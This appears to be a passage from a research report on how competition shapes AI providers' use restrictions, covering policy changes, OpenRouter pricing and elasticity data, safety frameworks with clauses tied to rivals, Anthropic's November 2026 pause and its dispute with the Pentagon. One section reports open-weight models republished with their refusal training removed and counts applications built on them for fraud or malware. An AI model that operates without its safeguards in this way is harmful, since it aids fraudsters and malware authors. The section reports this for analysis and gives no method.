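| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Extended human review from decisions to actions | Stricter |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Expanded the ban on helping to train rival models | Self-protective |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Required approval for resellers of model access | Self-protective |

The subjects of the changes are more informative than the totals, which mean little because splitting or merging a row would change them. Most of the looser changes helped lawful customers with money to spend, such as political campaigns, publishers, armies and lenders. The stricter ones mostly dealt with abuses that few legitimate customers want to commit, or with dangers that arose because models became more capable. This roughly fits the worked example's prediction that a restriction is harder to keep when it drives away more customers.

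The wording of Anthropic's ban on sexually explicit content has hardly changed since 2024, though many people would presumably pay for erotica. Customer demand also doesn't explain some additions, such as the bans on social scoring and on inferring people's emotions at work, which follow EU law.

A company's wording can't show why it changed a rule. Anthropic mentioned user feedback in 2025, which is a form of market pressure, but a monopolist's users could have complained just as much. OpenAI usually says it has clarified or updated a rule. Proving that competition caused a change would take internal documents, or a comparison with similar providers that faced fewer rivals, like the one Bennett and colleagues made for garages.

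### Exceptions for particular customers

A published policy also leaves out what a company has agreed with individual customers. In 2021 OpenAI set requirements for each application. Now most customers get the same rules automatically, and OpenAI reviews individually only those who want an exception. It says it considers who the partner is, what the partner plans to do, and how the partner will prevent misuse. An exception covers only that partner and use, and may come with written terms. OpenAI says its rules against mass domestic surveillance still apply to government customers.

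Anthropic's 2023 policy did not provide for government exceptions. By June 2024 Anthropic had added a sentence allowing it to adjust restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judged the remaining safeguards adequate, and that sentence has not changed since. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon was over the terms of such a contract.

No one outside either company can tell how much of its business relies on such exceptions, so a ban may cover a shrinking share of use even if its wording stays the same.

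### What providers disclose about enforcement

Developers appear to have disclosed more about enforcement after the first survey. In 2023, by Klyman's count, three of ten leading developers said how they enforced their policies. By May 2024, Klyman reported, ten of 14 had given at least some general information about enforcement, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they explained their decisions. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the second covered more developers and drew on reports that the developers helped to prepare. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

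A policy's wording is a poor guide to how it is enforced. Anthropic's reports show that its account bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026, though the wording of its policy did not change. More sign-ups, better detection or a wave of fake accounts could each explain the rise.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations on the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke its election rules, which is around five conversations in a sample of that size. A ban that affects so few people loses Anthropic almost no customers, so competition gives the company little reason to drop it. However, the figure leaves out businesses that connect their own software to Claude, which may be how a professional influence operation would work, and any violations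 that Anthropic's analysis missed.

*Terms of (Ab)Use*, by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, compared the terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. All six providers reserved the right to suspend or terminate accounts, but none explained which violations would lead to which penalty. A provider can therefore easily become more lenient without telling anyone, and a rival or customer would struggle to prove that it had.

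Enforcement gets harder still when one company sells another's model. At the time of Klyman's survey, Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including its own. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the 127 possible restrictions. To enforce all seven policies, Amazon would have to run several sets of checks or apply the strictest rules to every model, blocking uses that some developers allowed. Klyman found little evidence that companies selling other developers' models had set up checks to enforce those developers' rules.

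## Prices, switching and the demand for less restricted models

Under the break-even formula, a restriction is hardest to keep when a provider earns little on each customer and customers can easily find a less restrictive seller. The best public data on both conditions come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models. Sellers there charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word.

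### How fast prices have fallen

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, and the 2026 journal version (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis) also reports a thousandfold fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) dates the start of faster, competition-driven price cuts to May 2024 and attributes them to the launch of OpenAI's cheap GPT-4o mini and a price war involving the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

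The price of a given level of AI capability has continued to fall. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates from data up to October 2026 that it drops by about 71% a year. Nearly all of the drop comes from new models that offer more for the same money. Developers of closed models rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and two heavily used models became more expensive after their launch offers ended.

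Falling prices don't necessarily mean falling margins, because running a model has also become cheaper, and presumably so have the safety checks. Price competition threatens a restriction only if prices fall faster than the cost of serving customers, and price data alone can't show whether they do.

### Open-weight and closed models

Demirer and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were 87% to 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026, according to *Agent in a Bottle* (2026). The Chinese developer Z.ai charged $1.40 for GLM 5.3 and $0.15 for the smaller GLM 5.3 Flash. These models differ in capability, which accounts for part of the price gap.

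Much of the difference comes from who is allowed to sell the models. A closed model's developer chooses its resellers, which nearly always charge the developer's price, but anyone with enough computing power can host an open-weight model. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for OpenRouter's customers in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, and found that 14 open-weight models each had at least ten providers.

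The cheaper open models didn't win most of the market in 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models took 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue on OpenRouter, at about six times the price of open ones. Many customers paid more for a closed model that scored worse than an open one. Nagle and Yue couldn't tell whether they did so because of habit, trust in the brand, the cost of switching or wariness of foreign models. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that the open share stayed below 30%, but their monthly figures show it reaching 45% in August before falling to 25% in December.

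Volume has since shifted toward cheaper models and Chinese open-weight ones. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports, partly from third-party trackers, that Chinese open-weight models passed half of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2026. Models costing under $1 per million input tokens rose from 18% of requests in January to 41% in June. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November.

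Spending is distributed differently. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending on the platform's most lucrative type of task, writing software to a given design. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, came second with 10.1%. Opus 5.5 also ranked fourth by tokens in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* in early December. Anthropic has more use restrictions than most of its rivals, and they have not stopped it from selling an expensive model to customers who could switch in seconds.

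### How much buyers respond to price

Two studies of OpenRouter data give very different price elasticities. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open-weight model on the same day and estimated an elasticity of −1.11, so a host that cut its price by 10% would process about 11% more tokens. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, plotted price against use for all models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use.

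Quality is the main reason for the difference. Expensive models tend to be better, and better models attract more use, which hides the effect of price in a comparison across models. Customers of two hosts running the same model are buying nearly the same thing, so price affects their choice more. The same data show this, because Demirer and colleagues' own estimate halved to −0.55 when they ignored which model each host was running.

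Neither figure is a clean measure of what customers want. OpenRouter's software often chooses the host for the customer, partly by price, so the −1.11 partly measures how the software routes traffic. This makes little difference to a host, which loses the traffic either way. OpenRouter staff and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, wrote the second study. They have a commercial interest in the idea that customers need many different models. Their conclusion that demand barely responds to price rests on a simple trend line across models, which can't support it.

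Later estimates that adjust for quality fall between the two. Zhang and colleagues put the elasticity for a typical model at about −0.7 after adjusting for capability, speed and developer, but they think the true response may be larger because expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, groups each company's models into price tiers and finds an elasticity of −0.78, or about −1.10 under a different assumption about market size.

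| Study | What it compares | Extra use after a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-weight model | 11% |
| Lisk | Each company's models, grouped by tier | 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Individual models, adjusted for quality | 7% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | All models, unadjusted | 0.5–0.7% |

All of these elasticities are much smaller in magnitude than the −3.3 for the cheaper Fair Trade coffee. Capability matters much more than price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving a model's price would raise its use by about 60%, while improving its capability by one standard deviation would multiply its share by about fifteen.

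### Switching between models

Businesses that already use several models can most easily send blocked requests elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model, which the researchers took as a sign of experimentation.

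This suggests that few firms were routinely working around restrictions, but the evidence is weak. Almost all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's. A firm that kept its ordinary work on Azure and sent blocked requests to a less restrictive host would appear to use only one model.

Customers on OpenRouter move to new models quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from rival developers take about four fifths of what it loses in the first year. A new leading model typically becomes one of an application's ten most-used models within about a week. A developer that holds a model back for six weeks could therefore lose a large part of the period in which the model earns most. The delay probably costs the developer more than banning uses that few of its customers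 want.

Customers who leave a closed model seem to choose another closed model more often than an open one. Lisk estimated that when one product's price rises, demand for products of the same type (open or closed) responds about 15 times as strongly as demand for products of the other type. If so, Anthropic competes most closely with companies such as OpenAI and Google, and permissive open-weight models put less pressure on its rules than their low prices would suggest. But Lisk's data end in February 2026, so they miss most of this year's growth in Chinese models.

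### Roleplay and adult material

The clearest sign of demand for looser rules is roleplay, in which a user and a model act out characters or stories. Roleplay made up about 52% of open-weight tokens in data from Aubakirova and colleagues, who wrote that open models are "often less constrained by content filters". Closed models' share of all roleplay fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late that year.

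Most roleplay breaks no rules. A classifier labelled nearly 60% of roleplay tokens, across open and closed models combined, as role-playing games and 15.4% as adult material. If the adult share were the same for open-weight models alone, adult roleplay would be about 8% of their use.

Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the conversations and didn't measure refusals, so their explanation is a reasonable guess. Price could also explain much of the shift. Demirer and colleagues found that people mostly use less capable models for roleplay, and open-weight models offer that level of quality at a low price. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to compare a strict and a permissive model of similar quality at the same price.

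Roleplay is also a smaller part of the whole market than of open-weight use. Zhang and colleagues put it at 9.7% of the tokens OpenRouter classified by purpose, against 50.7% for programming. If 15.4% of roleplay is still adult material, a ban on erotica affects about 1.5% of tokens on the platform. A closed provider that sells mainly to programmers loses little business by keeping such a ban. Programming and technology made up over 80% of Claude's use in the 2025 data, although this may be partly because people who wanted erotica had already gone elsewhere.

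The ban matters more to a company that hosts models for roleplay. Roleplay customers are also unusually loyal. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a leading model's share of roleplay took about 29 weeks to halve, compared with nine weeks in programming. A host that won these customers with permissive rules could expect to keep them for some time, and would have a lot to lose by tightening the rules later.

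### Models with their safeguards removed

Open-weight developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a customer who switches from Claude to DeepSeek still gets a model trained to refuse some requests. Some people publish altered copies that no longer refuse. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and another 8,164 repackaged copies of them.

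These counts measure supply, and anyone can publish a model that nobody uses. Software built on the models is better evidence of demand. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended one. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. It called the rest ambiguous, and the largest group was general-purpose chatbots.

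Together, these applications had received about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and a single popular project can have more. Demand for models without safeguards therefore exists and is growing, but it looks small beside the trillions of tokens that ordinary customers buy every week. Market share is a poor measure of the danger because a small number of users can still do serious harm.

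At least one company sells access to less restricted models, with prices starting at $0.20 per million input tokens. That is close to the $0.15 Z.ai charged for GLM 5.3 Flash. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that customers pay a large premium for models that don't refuse requests.

### Who has room to keep a restriction

The same cost of enforcing a restriction raises the price of a cheap open-weight model by a larger percentage than the price of an expensive closed one. Suppose checking for misuse costs 10 cents per million input tokens and the seller passes this on in full. That adds 2% to the price of Claude Opus 5, and at an elasticity of −0.7 Anthropic would lose about 1.4% of its sales. It adds 67% to the price of GLM 5.3 Flash. At an elasticity of −1.11, a host that charged this while its competitors did not would lose over 40% of its sales, assuming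 that the elasticity, which was estimated from smaller price changes, holds for one this large.

The 10 cents is only an assumption, and a host could run cheaper checks or check only a sample of requests. But a fixed cost per token will always be a larger share of a cheap model's price than of an expensive one's. The leading closed developers sell something their customers can't get elsewhere, at least for a few months, so they can afford enforcement and can turn some people away. A host of an open-weight model can offer faster or more reliable service than its competitors, but they can offer the same model.

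*Memory Scarcity* puts the large cloud companies' operating margins on open-weight models above 33%, and those companies also have reputations and big corporate customers to protect.

### What the market data leave out

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. Zhang and colleagues point out that its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and model developers' own consumer products, such as the ChatGPT app. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who chose a marketplace so that they could switch. They are likely to be more sensitive to price and capability than a bank that spent months approving a supplier, so the data probably overstate the pressure on providers that sell mainly to large companies.

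The gap in consumer data could mean that demand for less restricted models is higher than OpenRouter's data suggest. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee for a chatbot doesn't see a price per token, so refusals may be one of the few differences they notice between two apps. Adult material may also be a larger share of what consumers want than of what software developers buy. OpenRouter's data also exclude models that people run on their own computers, which anyone who wants to keep a forbidden use private has good reason to do.

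## Safety conditions that providers tie to what rivals do

A developer that holds back a model gives up part of the short period in which the model would earn most. Even so, several large developers have promised to hold models back until certain safeguards are ready. Some have published the conditions under which they might relax this promise because of a competitor, which shows how they expect competition to affect their own rules.

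### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is a developer's published promise to put safeguards in place once a model reaches a stated level of capability. It limits what the developer itself may train or release, whereas an acceptable use policy limits what customers do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI itself. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In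 that case OpenAI promises to stop development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

The safeguards against misuse are largely the tools that enforce an acceptable use policy. OpenAI can train the model to refuse, monitor its use, or limit access to people it trusts. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether these safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

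In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle that risk through other rules, including its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. Fortune (2025) described this as turning mandatory tests for disinformation risks into a voluntary consideration. The change replaced a safety condition with a use restriction, which can only catch misuse after the model is on sale.

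### When a rival's conduct changes the promise

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

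OpenAI's stated reason is that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. The traders in Ziegler and colleagues' study had the same excuse when anyone else could supply the whole market.

The requirement to stay above the rival prevents a downward spiral only among developers that accept it. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and OpenAI and a rival both start at eight. If the rival drops to three, OpenAI may drop to four. A rival with the same clause can't then use OpenAI's four as a reason to go below three, so the decline stops. A rival without the clause can drop to one, and OpenAI may follow it to two.

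An open-weight developer would score close to the bottom on misuse however careful it was, because it can't monitor its users. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Many of those models are open-weight. The first part of OpenAI's test could therefore be met within about a year of OpenAI reaching a threshold. The decision would then depend on whether loosening adds meaningfully to the overall risk, which OpenAI judges itself.

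The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser. Google wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole field applies them, and that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and revised it in February 2026. Press reports at the time said the company had dropped its promise to hold back a model whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Instead, it would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also reportedly committed to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic justified the change by saying that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors pressed ahead.

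OpenAI can loosen its safeguards only if a rival is careless, whereas the condition reported for Anthropic ends its promise to delay if it falls behind, even when the company in front is careful. But a commitment to match competitors can also raise Anthropic's standards, while OpenAI's clause only provides for lowering them.

*Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, an anonymous article in Atlas Daily, reports second-hand that Max Tegmark told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

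Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which it uses to comply with the California law SB 53 and other regulations. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Competition can therefore most easily weaken the Anthropic promises that go beyond the law.

### Selling a model to some customers only

A developer can also release a model only to selected customers, giving up some sales but not the whole market. Anthropic let the launch partners of its Project Glasswing use its Mythos Preview model for defensive security work, then extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic treats ransomware as having almost no legitimate defensive use, but finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who the user is.

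OpenAI has used identity checks more widely, and in 2025 it began requiring organisations to verify with a government-issued ID before using some of its most advanced models through its API.

Screening customers costs a developer less than a ban because it keeps the buyers with the clearest legitimate need, who may also be willing to pay the most. Screening becomes less useful once a competitor sells a similar model to anyone, because customers who fail the check can buy that one instead.

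It can be hard to tell how voluntary a restriction is. Parekh (2026) writes in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. A company that expects the government to step in has a commercial reason to restrict access first.

### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two separate delays, which some news coverage reported as one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents them as steps towards the industry-wide legislation he wants.

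Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. No security incident prompted the decision, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary.

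The other delay concerns sales and is more relevant to use restrictions. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei calls the delays costly. He also said the company had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

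A leading model's revenue share on OpenRouter halves in twelve weeks. If the timing of that decline depends on when rivals release their models, a model released six weeks late would lose roughly 29% of the revenue it would otherwise have earned. The loss could be smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling its current models and might make up some of the lost time.

Investors didn't seem worried by the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors may value caution, or they may have thought six weeks was too short to matter. The rise is weak evidence of either, because it covers a single morning and rumours also circulated that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption. Nolan also reported that the company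 was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, a sacrifice that doesn't depend on when a model goes on sale.

### How little six weeks slows the technology

A training delay can be expensive for the company without doing much to slow dangerous capabilities. In a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Anthropic's training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits.

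Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. Amodei wants the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project expects these waits to matter more than the training delay if developers apply them to every new model while AI speeds up its own development.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
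|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model to estimate that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the 14-day offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

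All these figures are medians or single runs from one model of a process nobody has observed. They also measure how soon the technology arrives and leave out the misuse that the release pause is meant to prevent. A fraudster can't misuse an AI model that Anthropic hasn't released, so the pause could prevent harm even if it didn't slow AI progress at all. How much harm it prevents depends on whether the fraudster can get equally good help elsewhere.

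### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

Companies' record on earlier voluntary promises helps show how far to trust these conditions. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues, including Klyman, scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

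The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may protect their weights well but say little about it, since describing a defence can help an attacker. Still, the study shows that for most of the companies, outsiders couldn't confirm that this promise was being kept. A rival deciding whether to keep its own side of a bargain would have the same difficulty.

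### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed a broader voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

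The accord has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes it as "morally binding" and says legislation is possible later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force, though Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, noted that the vice president had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

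The government has since added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, because anyone can check whether it has hired an auditor by then.

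Since all six companies take on similar costs, the accord should not put any of them at much of a disadvantage to the others. It does not cover DeepSeek, Alibaba or the small inference hosts, which are the most likely to undercut the signatories on price. It also deals with how companies control their own systems, so a signatory could meet every deadline and still loosen its acceptable use policy.

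### An exit or a promise the company can keep

Sceptics can argue that a clause tied to rivals releases a company from its promise just when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. On this view, any company will hold back a dangerous model while its competitors do the same, so a safety promise is most useful when they don't. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all. Amodei had compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, and Karpf replied that bank regulators matter only because they can impose serious penalties. Karpf also pointed out that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to postpone selling shares to the public.

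The argument for these clauses starts from the premise that an unconditional promise is worth little if nobody expects the company to keep it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If they are right, a company that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do will probably rewrite the promise later, as Anthropic reportedly did. A narrower promise that depends on what rivals do may last.

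A conditional promise can also encourage rivals to cooperate. In the milder game described earlier, a provider should keep a restriction if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that its rival will, and a public promise to match the rival's restraint could raise the rival's estimate above that level. But this works only if the rival would lose something when the provider dropped its restriction. A developer that cares only about sales would be glad to see OpenAI keep strict safeguards, and a threat to drop them might not change its behavior unless it also feared the scandals and new laws that could follow.

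Amodei thinks cooperation can also spread through recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked the idea but worried that candidates might praise a practice just to get the job, which would mislead the other companies. He also objected that Anthropic, by staying at the front to set an example, pushes its rivals to develop AI faster.

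In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that preceded the pause, Amodei committed Anthropic to taking only one of three proposed steps on its own, which was to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Limits on the pace of development would need the other companies to take part, and some forms of cooperation would need government support because of legal obstacles. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. They gave up nothing by agreeing, whereas Anthropic gave something up with its November delays and had no promise that its rivals would follow.

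That fits the credible reading better than the sceptical one, at least for a company near the front with customers who will pay high prices. But it is a single decision over a period of weeks, and Anthropic's reported policy already called for delay when it was ahead and the risk was significant. A better test would be whether a company that had fallen behind still held back a model it could sell.

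Outsiders could judge OpenAI's clause more easily than Anthropic's or Google's, because OpenAI has to announce that it is loosening its safeguards and show that they remain stricter than the rival's. A fixed minimum would strengthen the promise, since the minimum now falls with the least careful developer to reach the threshold. An outside auditor could also confirm the rival's conduct, so that the company that gains from loosening its rules doesn't decide alone whether it may.

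## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

Few providers have had to choose publicly between keeping a use restriction and keeping a large customer. Anthropic faced that choice in February 2026, when it refused to delete two restrictions from its terms for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon moved its work to Anthropic's competitors and used its government authority to declare the company a risk to national security. The case is therefore evidence about competition only as far as the effects of an ordinary loss of business can be separated from those of the declaration.

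### The terms before the dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports these terms from more than 400 heavily redacted pages that The Intercept obtained by suing the government.

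Claude was the first leading model approved for classified networks, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a note to government contractors from the law firm Mayer Brown.

Anthropic had already loosened its policy for military customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. It couldn't see the military's prompts, and the only monitoring tool on the government version stored its scores where Anthropic couldn't read them and couldn't block anything.

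Anthropic therefore spent nothing on monitoring compliance with these two restrictions. They existed only as contract terms, which usually survive because hardly anyone reads them, but the Pentagon read these.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every use restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

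Hegseth's order had the opposite effect of a rule that holds all sellers to the same restriction. When a dominant buyer demands the same clause from every seller, any seller that keeps the restriction loses that buyer.

Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons that choose their own targets, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. A Pentagon spokesman replied in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

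The two sides seem to have disagreed more about who should decide what the military does than about what it should do. A promise to obey the law didn't address Amodei's concern about surveillance, which was that the law allowed too much. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected to needing a company's permission. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Michael took this offer of some flexibility as a demand for a role in approving military operations.

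On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite", according to another Anthropic executive, whose account is undisputed. He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic didn't accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat treated Claude as essential, which contradicted the idea that it was too dangerous to use.

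Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them six months to phase the products out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The formal letters, dated 3 March, were narrower. Mayer Brown noted that they covered Pentagon procurement and left contractors free to use Claude in their other work. This was the first time the Pentagon had given an American company this label, and it did so under two laws.

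| Measure | What it barred | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Federal agencies using Anthropic's products | Blocked |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked |
| Label under a defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Anthropic supplying national security systems | Set aside |
| Label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Claude in Pentagon systems, including contractors' work on them | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

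### OpenAI's deal and the question of refusals

Hours after Anthropic lost its contract, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that the Pentagon had agreed to red lines similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI has since amended the deal, so the announced terms may no longer be current.

It is hard to see why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's red lines but punished Anthropic for its own, if the two sets were as similar as they sounded. Perhaps OpenAI's wording left the Pentagon to judge what counted as a breach. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, having just lost the business to OpenAI. The Pentagon may also have wanted to make an example of Anthropic by then. The contract documents released so far are too heavily redacted to settle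 the question.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an updated version of OpenAI's contract in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number.

OpenAI says the clause comes from an early draft, that it rejected the language, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Whichever account is right, the Pentagon asked for the clause while it was still negotiating with Anthropic.

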